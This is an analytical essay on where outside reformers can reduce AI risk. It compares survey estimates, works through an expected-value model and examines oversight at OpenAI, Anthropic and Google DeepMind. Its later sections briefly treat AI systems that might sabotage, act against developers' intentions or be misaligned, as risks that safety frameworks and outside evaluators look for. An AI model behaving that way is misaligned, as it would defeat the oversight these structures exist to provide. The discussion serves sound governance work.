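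EIP added that the results would have been affected if the database contained too many researchers who were unusually pessimistic about AI. There is good reason to suspect that it did, because Convergence Analysis warned that people who estimate existential risks are usually people who already worry about them, and that many of the numbers are little more than quick guesses. There are no past human extinctions to check them against. Aird also called the estimates "unlikely to be very independent", since many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or talked at length, which makes any agreement between them weaker evidence than it appears.

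Surveys of other groups give lower, or at least much more varied, figures for AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares AI systems' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers, who had estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The researchers' median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so an average hides how much they disagree.

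Estimates of the total risk also differ. A few months after EIP's study, a forecasting tournament brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. EIP's 8 percent is higher than both, although it also covers collapses that some people survive.

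More discussion does not seem to close the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 experts and forecasters who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The worried group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other, even after hearing its best arguments. A ranking that depends on this probability should probably show results for both estimates.

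AI's share of the risk matters more for choosing an institution, though, than the absolute size of the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, addresses this share more directly. It asked AI experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert attributes about 67 percent of this risk to AI. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant, the share is roughly 30 percent.

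A catastrophe on that scale is not necessarily existential, and a panel of AI experts may have some of the same bias as Aird's estimators. Even so, this evidence supports AI's large share of the risk better than what EIP had in 2022. It also makes the premise conditional on how fast AI progresses, which the ranking did not.

### Companies or governments

AI companies are not necessarily the best institutions to improve, even if most of the risk comes from AI. EIP expected nearly all of the seven institutions that did well on both measures to be central to developing or governing advanced AI, and three of the seven belong to the US government or the Chinese Communist Party. Moss thought DeepMind and OpenAI were on the list because of their role in AI, while the others were powerful regardless and would therefore matter for AI too. This argument supports improving the White House as much as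 improving an AI lab.

Governments can overrule developers. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 closed to all foreign nationals. The order did not meet the panel's definition of a restriction because the models were already public, but it was a clear use of government power over a developer's products.

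Responsibility is hard to divide when several bodies could each stop the same disaster. Suppose DeepMind's managers, Alphabet's board and a regulator could all block a dangerous release. Giving each full credit would count the same risk three times. EIP tried to avoid this by crediting a parent body only for its direct influence over a subsidiary, such as choosing its leader, but admitted that dividing responsibility required many judgement calls.

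Competition between developers further weakens the case for any one company. EIP counted two major laboratories explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence. The more rivals there are, the less one company's restraint achieves by itself, because another may soon release a similar system. But rivals may also copy a company's good practices, which would make its influence larger than its market share.

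### Whether outsiders can change anything

EIP's readers were most doubtful about capacity for change. One of them, who worked in AI governance, thought the top institutions seemed to rank highly because of their power, not because of any sign that outsiders could influence them. Meta, for example, ranked near the top even though EIP reported that its leaders had mostly treated pressure from employees and the public as an unavoidable part of doing business. The reader also argued that employing effective altruists does not make an institution easy to change, because markets, culture and internal systems may matter more.

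Moss replied that the model already assumed that larger, more bureaucratic organisations, and those socially further from effective altruism, would be harder to influence unless specific evidence suggested otherwise. He conceded that the estimates were fuzzy, since judging this well usually takes inside knowledge that the team mostly lacked. On Meta, he thought that protests with no visible effect might still have made later efforts more likely to succeed, but that this was difficult to tell from outside. He also mentioned sharing seven LinkedIn contacts with the White House chief of staff, which may help someone get a meeting but is weak evidence that the meeting would change anything.

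The results partly support the critics. Eight of the 13 institutions that ranked highest on either measure were also among those the experts had most often named as powerful. EIP took this overlap as a reason to begin with the most powerful institutions instead of the most accessible ones. But it could equally mean that capacity for change had made little difference to the scores.

The assumptions about success were generous. One reader of the spreadsheet took it to assume that a serious effort would halve the risk passing through the Executive Office of the President, and that 40 percent of this improvement would have happened anyway. Moss corrected the reader's account of the spending but did not dispute these figures. Halving that risk for $100 million would be a remarkable achievement, given how much others already spend trying to influence the office.

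Another reader asked how anyone would educate Alphabet's directors about AI safety or influence Amazon, and to what end. Moss answered that specific proposals were largely outside the scope of the study and would come later in the year. In the near future, EIP expected to direct money, job-seekers and expert contacts towards promising projects rather than run programmes itself. It had listed four speculative ideas, only one of which was aimed at an AI company: education in AI safety for Alphabet's board. The others were a group in Congress concerned with future generations, help for the World Health Organization in preparing for pandemics, and a unit on new technologies in the National Security Council.

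The best choice of institution also depends on the adviser. EIP distinguished reformers who specialise in an issue, an audience or a product, such as forecasting, from those who go wherever the opportunity seems largest. It thought more people should follow the largest opportunity, which is the reasoning behind retargeting. But it also observed that specialists in one audience can have great influence there and much less elsewhere. An adviser with ten years of contacts in the British civil service cannot use them at a company in San Francisco, so that adviser may do more good at a lower-ranked institution.

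### OpenAI after 2022

EIP was optimistic about OpenAI because it thought the company's "small size and altruistic roots" would make it more open to feedback than the established institutions on the list. OpenAI then had about 250 employees, the fewest of any institution EIP ranked, and a nonprofit owned its commercial arm. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, which led to a board seat for Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, later replaced him.

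In 2022, EIP already considered OpenAI's direction less clear and more controversial than before, because the company was focusing more on making AI more capable and some of its leading safety researchers had left.

OpenAI is no longer small. In February, *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, NVIDIA and SoftBank, about 1,100 times the $100 million that EIP had imagined spending on each institution. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a further round in November. Money doesn't automatically buy influence, but an outside adviser now competes for the managers' attention with investors who have tens of billions of dollars at stake. Amazon, which invested $50 billion, was also one of EIP's seven top institutions, and EIP thought effective altruists had relatively little presence there.

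The altruistic roots also seem to matter less. Toner left the board after its failed attempt to remove the chief executive in 2023, which closed one of the routes that EIP had described. OpenAI reportedly wants its employees to focus on short-term revenue before it sells shares to the public (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). This press report is limited evidence of how the company treats safety advice, but it fits the direction that worried EIP in 2022.

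There is some evidence on the other side. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The arrangement provides for discussions with employees and for publishing results. So OpenAI is still willing to give outsiders considerable access, which makes influence possible. Its managers can still decide what to do about the findings.

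EIP treats large, bureaucratic institutions as harder to change, so by its criteria OpenAI should now score much lower for openness than in 2022. Its overall rank may not have fallen, because a larger company could also control more of the risk. If OpenAI's share of AI risk had doubled while the chance of influencing the company had halved, the two changes would cancel out.

### What would have happened anyway

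The remaining premise, that the improvement would not happen without the effort, is harder to support if AI companies are easy to influence. EIP assumed that institutions close to effective altruism were easier to change. DeepMind did well on this count because many people from the movement worked there or were involved with it. But those people were presumably already pushing for safety, so a new adviser might add less.

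Moss used this reasoning when a reader suggested ranking Open Philanthropy. He doubted that it would have reached the top group, partly because outsiders had little room to improve it. The same could be true of an AI laboratory with a large safety team. By contrast, EIP called Amazon "perhaps a prime growth market" because it had so few reformers of this kind. The best target may therefore be a company that is open to advice but has not yet had much of it.

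AI companies also have their own reasons to prevent some disasters. A model that leaks customers' data or visibly helps a criminal is bad for business, and a company would probably fix such problems without help from longtermists. It has less reason to spend money on dangers that would mostly harm other people or appear only years later. Advice on those dangers is more likely to have counterfactual impact, but managers may also be less inclined to take it.

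### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on these judgements. It is much simpler than EIP's model and uses none of its scores. The value of working on an institution is:

value = risk passing through the institution × share removable × chance of success × counterfactual share

The share removable is how much of that risk better decisions would eliminate if the effort succeeded. The counterfactual share is the part of the improvement that nobody else would have achieved. Risks are in percentage points, so a 6 percent chance of catastrophe is 6 points.

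Suppose that AI carries 6 points of existential risk and everything else carries 2. An AI company controls 10 percent of the AI risk, or 0.6 points, and better decisions could remove a tenth of that. An effort to improve those decisions has a 20 percent chance of success, and half of the improvement would have happened anyway. The value of the effort is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006 points.

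A government office controls 8 percent of the AI risk and 15 percent of the other risk, for a total of 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78 points. This is more than the company controls, but the office is harder to influence, with a 10 percent chance of success. The other two figures are the same as for the company. The value is 0.78 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0039 points, so the company is better by about half.

The order changes with the size of the AI risk, even if everything else stays the same:

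| AI risk (points) | Value of the company | Value of the office | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.0015 | Office |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | Office |
| 2.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | Equal |
| 6 | 0.0060 | 0.0039 | Company |
| 20 | 0.0200 | 0.0095 | Company |

The top and bottom rows use the estimates of the sceptical and worried groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration. A sceptic should prefer the office by a factor of about 13, and a worried expert should prefer the company by a factor of two. The office loses less value when its supporters are wrong about AI, because it also deals with pandemics and wars.

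The two institutions are equally good when AI makes up 56 percent of the total risk. In 2026, the median expert put that share at 30 percent if progress is slow and 67 percent if it is rapid. With the invented inputs in this example, someone who expects rapid progress should therefore choose the company and someone who expects slow progress should choose the office, even if they agree about everything else.

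The chance of success matters just as much. With AI risk back at 6 points, halving the company's chance from 20 to 10 percent lowers its value to 0.003 points, which is below the office's. The two switch places at 13 percent. Hardly anyone could know whether an effort to change an AI company has a 13 or a 20 percent chance of success.

Like EIP's model, the formula also leaves out the chance of doing harm. If advice to the company backfired, perhaps by helping it build a dangerous system sooner, it might add as much risk as success would remove, 0.06 points. In that case, a 10 percent chance of backfiring would cancel the whole expected gain. For the government office, a 5 percent chance would be enough.

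## Boards and trusts that can overrule an AI company's management

In the invented example, advising the AI company beat advising the government office only if the effort had more than a 13 percent chance of success. At a real company, that chance depends heavily on who receives the advice. An adviser can teach a company's directors how a dangerous model might behave and which questions to ask about it. But this improves decisions only if the directors can act on what they learn, and at AI companies it is hard to tell whether they can.

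### Four powers, and whether anyone can use them

In most companies, stockholders elect a board of directors. The board hires and supervises the chief executive, who runs the company. Directors usually work part-time, and much of what they know about the company comes from its managers.

A body that oversees an AI company may have the power to appoint and remove directors, dismiss the chief executive, stop the release of a model, or obtain information without relying on management. Appointing directors works slowly, but it determines who will later hold the other powers. Dismissing the chief executive is quick but too drastic for a disagreement over one product, and stopping that product's release is a more precise response. The first three powers help little if the overseers hear about a model's dangers only from the executives who want to launch it.

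A body's formal power is what the law, a contract or the company's charter allows it to do. The power it can use in practice is usually smaller, because its members have to learn of a problem in time and agree on what to do about it. Their decision then has to survive the reaction of employees, investors and customers, who may have no formal say.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had a great deal of formal power in 2023. It belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, and investors could not vote the directors out. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him soon left.

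The board had the legal power to replace the chief executive, but no practical way to replace the rest of the company. An AI developer consists largely of skilled people and borrowed or invested money, and both can go elsewhere. If enough staff had left, the company could have done little, even with the directors' legal authority intact.

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, prompted the chief executive's dismissal. The episode therefore does not show whether a board could have stopped the release of a dangerous model. Employees who were furious at losing their chief executive might have accepted a delay to one product, especially if the directors had shown them evidence of a specific danger.

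The board's stated complaint was about the information it received from Altman. Directors who think the chief executive has misled them cannot be sure of anything else he tells them, and dismissal may then seem like the only remedy. Directors also need information to defend their decisions, as well as to make them. With a source that did not depend on Altman, the board might have found that its suspicions were wrong, or found evidence that would have persuaded the staff.

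### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only 26 percent of the company but controls it through the right to appoint and remove every director. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms this right.

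According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum also covers the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

This is a better tool than the one the board used in 2023, because the committee can object to a model without trying to remove the person in charge. Its decision should therefore provoke a smaller reaction and has a better chance of lasting. But under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee acts, so the committee has to hear about a problem before the launch and be confident enough to contradict people who know the model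 better than it does.

Its members may also have reasons to hold back. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation has a similar conflict of interest, because halting an important model could reduce the value of its 26 percent stake in the company. Aprill still thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little control over the business.

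OpenAI has tried to reduce this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. He could use what he learns there when voting on the foundation's board, which can replace the entire commercial board. But he has only one vote, so he would have to persuade other foundation directors, some of whom also sit on the commercial board.

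Outsiders can't easily tell how well these arrangements work because, as Aprill pointed out, companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. Even a long period without a halted release would prove little, since the committee might be too weak to stop anything, or managers might take it seriously enough to fix problems before it has to act.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic began with a different problem, how to make directors answer to someone other than investors. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and directors often receive shares as pay. Anthropic argued that this works badly when a company's actions greatly affect people who have no dealings with it. Customers can refuse to pay for a bad product, but members of the public have no such option when an AI model causes a catastrophe that harms them.

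Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's commercial company now is. This lets its directors weigh the public's interests against profit and gives them some protection if investors sue, but it gives the public no way to hold them to account. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls adding this trust to a public benefit corporation Anthropic's main innovation. Only the trust holds Anthropic's Class T shares, which bring no profits but let it elect and remove directors. The number of board seats it can fill rose in stages and is now four of seven.

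Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This keeps investors out of the selection, but the founding choices can influence later ones for a long time. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or make people doubt the trustees' independence.

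Anthropic expected the trust to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure leaders have reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in its stock market filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice.

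The company must also notify the trust before taking certain actions that could greatly change the business. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which analyzes the company's charter as it stood shortly before the listing. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust as able to block important decisions, but Anthropic's own description promises the trust only advance notice. The trustees may have had further rights under unpublished terms. They can also respond to a notice by asking the directors they elected to oppose the plan.

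Nothing in this lets the trust directly stop a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to refer such a decision even to the board. If Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to intervene, or replace them with people who would. Replacing directors could easily take longer than launching the model. OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer power to stop a release.

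### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before that, the company asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for its seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the American public, states that a single Class F share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. These matters include the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

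The founders can therefore fill three seats and the trust can fill four. Public investors elect no directors unless the founders fail to reach a majority among themselves, in which case the founders' votes generally follow those of the ordinary voting shares. This is a substantial change from the original design, in which later investors elected their own director so that the board would always hear their views.

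The filing labels one of the trust's four seats "designated", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust wants to fill that seat, or to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and leave the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on the committee. Anthropic could appoint her because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling stockholder from its requirement for an independent nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

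So if the committee and the employees oppose the trust, it can be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's staff had no formal say over the board but still helped to defeat it. The employees' vote at Anthropic gives staff a limited formal say, which could settle a dispute before it turns into a revolt. Whether this protects safety depends on what the employees want. Many may have joined because they worry about AI, but many also own shares that would lose value if the company held back its best products.

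### Whether the trust is powerless

Long before the founders received their special share, critics worried that the trust could be undone. Anthropic had said from the start that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. A 60 percent threshold would let a few big investors override the trustees, whereas a 95 percent threshold would make the trustees very hard to remove.

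Anthropic's defence was that the trust is an experiment, and that people rarely get experiments like this right on the first try. It expected to make most changes by agreement with the trustees. It called the override a "failsafe" and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. It also said it was not yet ready to offer the trust as an example for others.

This is a sensible reason for having some way to correct mistakes. But stockholders could use an override against trustees who are doing exactly what Anthropic appointed them to do, as well as against trustees who are behaving foolishly. The rising majorities help, but nobody can judge how much without the figures. loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. loops also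 called on Anthropic to publish that agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

The risk from investors has probably fallen since then. Anthropic's strategic business partners, which presumably include large investors such as Amazon and Google, mostly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires. The founders also hold a majority of the votes, so other stockholders can't win an ordinary vote against them, but the trust's survival now depends more on the founders. The structure protects Anthropic quite well from investors who want faster profits, but gives much less protection if the founders misjudge a danger or come to see one differently because of the money involved.

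### The trust's record

The trust has appointed Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as directors. (Anthropic did not name the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment, but loops deduced its role from the other seats.) These appointments do not show whether the trust would confront management, because the founders may have been happy with all of them.

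The trust's majority on the board was also brief. When Liddell joined, the board had six members, according to Anthropic, and three of them held the trust's seats. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the trust four of seven directors, but one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, including one over whether to release a model, unless he had a conflict of interest.

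The seat was still empty in late October, so for at least five months the trust had the right to a majority and did not use it. This is a different problem from the one critics usually raise, which is whether someone could take the trust's power away. Finding a good director for a company this important may take that long, and the trustees might have moved faster in a serious dispute. But a majority would be of little use in an emergency if the trustees first had to find, vet and appoint another director.

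The trustees have changed almost completely as well. The original five were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, an effective altruism organisation; Christiano, who is now at the OpenAI Foundation; and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who worked in global health. Only Shah remains, as chair. In late October one place was vacant, and the other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the American central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month.

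Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four members made their name in AI safety, which supports his view. This may matter less than it seems, because a trustee mainly chooses directors and stands up to a chief executive when necessary. Someone who has run a central bank during a financial crisis has practice making unpopular decisions. But trustees who cannot judge technical evidence themselves depend on others to tell them when a crisis has arrived, and their independence is less useful if those others are Anthropic's managers.

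Trustees can also be less independent if they are free to move straight to a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). By late October he had left the trust, and Anthropic said that he stepped down to join the company. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But a future trustee who hopes to make the same move has a reason to avoid quarrels with the company's leaders. A waiting period between the two roles would largely remove this problem.

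The trust may become much stronger later, because it will have the largest say in choosing the board once most of the founders have gone and their special stock no longer exists. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election at a time, which makes a hostile takeover harder. This is reassuring if the most dangerous decisions about AI are decades away, but if those decisions come in the next few years, the founders will probably still be in charge.

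### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no outside trust or foundation above it. It belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. This lets them elect every director, whereas the founders' shares at Anthropic can fill only a minority of the board.

Within DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a project should go ahead and on what conditions, and the AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from future systems. Their members know the technology far better than most directors do, so managers who want good advice can get it. But if managers reject the advice, the councils cannot appeal to an independent body that controls the board.

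An adviser who educated Alphabet's directors would reach people with formal authority over the whole group, including the power to replace its chief executive. But the directors also oversee advertising, cloud computing and Alphabet's other businesses, which leaves them less time for AI safety. Alphabet is also not a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a weaker legal basis for giving up profit to protect the public.

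| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directors | The foundation chooses them all | The trust fills four seats, one of them subject to a possible employee vote; the founders fill three | Alphabet's stockholders, among whom the founders have most of the votes |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The commercial company's board | The board | Alphabet's management and board |
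| Stop a release | The foundation's safety committee can overrule the chief executive | The board could intervene, but Frazier saw no rule that refers the decision to it | Google's and Alphabet's leaders |
| Get information | A foundation director observes the commercial board | The trust receives notice of certain major actions | Internal councils advise the managers |

### Ethics boards

Advisers have suggested several ways to improve this kind of oversight, but most of the detailed proposals date from before 2025, when fewer of today's boards and trusts existed.

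In these proposals, an AI ethics board would advise the directors and monitor how well they handle ethical questions. It could comment on research priorities, review releases or interpret the company's principles. Early attempts at some companies were discouraging. Google closed an external advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over two of its appointees. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board.

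Axon's board is a useful test of the claim that information is worthless without the power to act. Its members had no authority to stop the drones, but their resignations attracted a lot of attention, and Axon paused the project at about the same time. People without formal power can therefore sometimes influence a decision by resigning publicly. They can do this only once, however, and the company then loses the advisers who understood the problem. It also works only when the public can follow the dispute, and a disagreement over a confidential safety test is much harder to explain than one over armed drones in schools.

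Companies can give an ethics board more power by making its decisions binding or by letting it choose directors. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but they concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of AI models. Anthropic's trust is the strongest example of the second approach. It can replace some of the directors who decide individual cases, but cannot decide those cases itself.

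### Training directors and checking what managers tell them

Training board members is the proposal closest to the older work on institutional decisions. The Effective Institutions Project suggested AI safety education for Alphabet's board in 2022. Companies can also appoint directors who already know the subject, as the OpenAI Foundation did with Christiano.

Training probably helps most where directors have votes but little technical background. In October, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan knows how a drug company decides whether a product is safe, and Liddell has been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. Both have experience of large risks, but neither is an AI researcher. A few days learning what a safety test can and cannot detect might change the questions they ask. The same training would achieve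 less for an advisory group whose reports managers can ignore.

A bad report can mislead even a well-trained director. Internal auditors address this problem by checking whether the company does what its managers say it does. They work for the company but report to the board or one of its committees, which ideally also sets their budget and decides whether to dismiss the head of internal audit.

Suppose a company promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and the managers tell the board that a model has passed. An internal auditor would check whether the staff tested the version the company is about to release, whether they had enough time, and whether anyone removed an awkward result from the summary. The directors would still decide how much danger is acceptable, but they could compare the auditor's account with the managers'.

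OpenAI and Anthropic both now have board committees for safety. There is much less public evidence that either company has internal auditors who examine safety work and report to those committees. Both are instead adopting a related idea, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI announced its first four in November 2026, and Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that it would accept such evaluators too. Outsiders may be more willing than employees to criticise a company, but they see only what their agreement with it covers. An internal auditor with the board's backing can follow a problem from one department to another.

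The value of either arrangement depends on who receives the findings first. A chief executive who receives them first can delay them until after a launch or explain them away. At OpenAI, a warning sent straight to the Safety and Security Committee would reach people who can halt the model that week. At Anthropic, the safety and risk committee has two members on a seven-seat board, so even if both were convinced, they would probably need two more directors' support to overrule management.

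## Safety frameworks and the decision to release a model

A warning can reach OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's directors only if someone inside the company has found a danger. Staff look for dangers mostly under the company's safety framework, and managers usually make release decisions without a board vote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023. In September of that year, Anthropic became the first company to adopt one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers that had published one.

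Safety frameworks were meant to put pressure on companies before they faced a hard choice. If a company has said publicly that a certain kind of model is unsafe to train without specific protections, its managers have a strong reason to get them ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea, lists this among the original goals. Setting the standard early also guards against motivated reasoning, because people don't yet know whether their own product will meet it.

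### Naming a danger and setting a threshold

Companies test only for dangers they have thought of, so the process starts with a list of risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research.

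OpenAI's list suggests that regulation can influence which risks a company tests for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced this version, it stopped testing for manipulation and said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people use its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements, includes manipulation again, probably because the European Union's code of practice names it as a risk to assess.

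The next step is to set a threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous without extra protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Google starts with a disaster and works out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause it. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe.

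These definitions leave a lot to judgement. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the overall pace of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the overall pace has to rise, so a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made researchers much faster but other obstacles slowed them down equally. The clarification is defensible, since Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration. But Anthropic had already revised the definition in April, and a company that keeps adjusting a threshold as its models improve loses part of the benefit of setting it early.

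### Testing the model and judging the safeguards

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. Its testers try out specific threats and give the model tools and extra computing power to see what a determined user could get from it. They also set an alert level below the threshold, so that they can spot a model that might reach the threshold before the next full assessment. Later versions get a lighter check unless their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion.

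If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. These may include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model, and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). For its most serious thresholds, Google asks for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

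It is often unclear how sure a company must be that a model is safe before releasing it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that OpenAI said so little about the required level of assurance in the 2025 version that the framework was not much of a commitment. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and wants proportionate safeguards that balance safety with innovation. Two careful people could apply that standard to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

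### Making the decision and recording the reasons

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with every model, so the officer also approves individual decisions between reports.

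OpenAI also leaves the release decision to its chief executive or his delegate. At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the framework, welcomed the new tracked levels and stronger security but called the governance section thin and said outside accountability was limited.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
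|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Internal experts draft a report | An internal group reviews the evidence and advises | Staff test the model, with outside experts as needed |
| Decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or his delegate | Launch Review forum |
| Overrule | The board | The foundation's safety committee | Google's and Alphabet's leaders |
| Review afterwards | Next Risk Report and a yearly outside check of procedure | Investigation of safety incidents | Monitoring after launch |

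A written record lets directors check the reasoning and others learn from it later. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all of its behaviour. Another is that, if such misalignment exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

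Readers can attach very different numbers to phrases like these. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.4 percent. If the phrases mean 5 and 50 percent, it is 2.5 percent, about six times as high. Directors need to know which numbers the writers meant.

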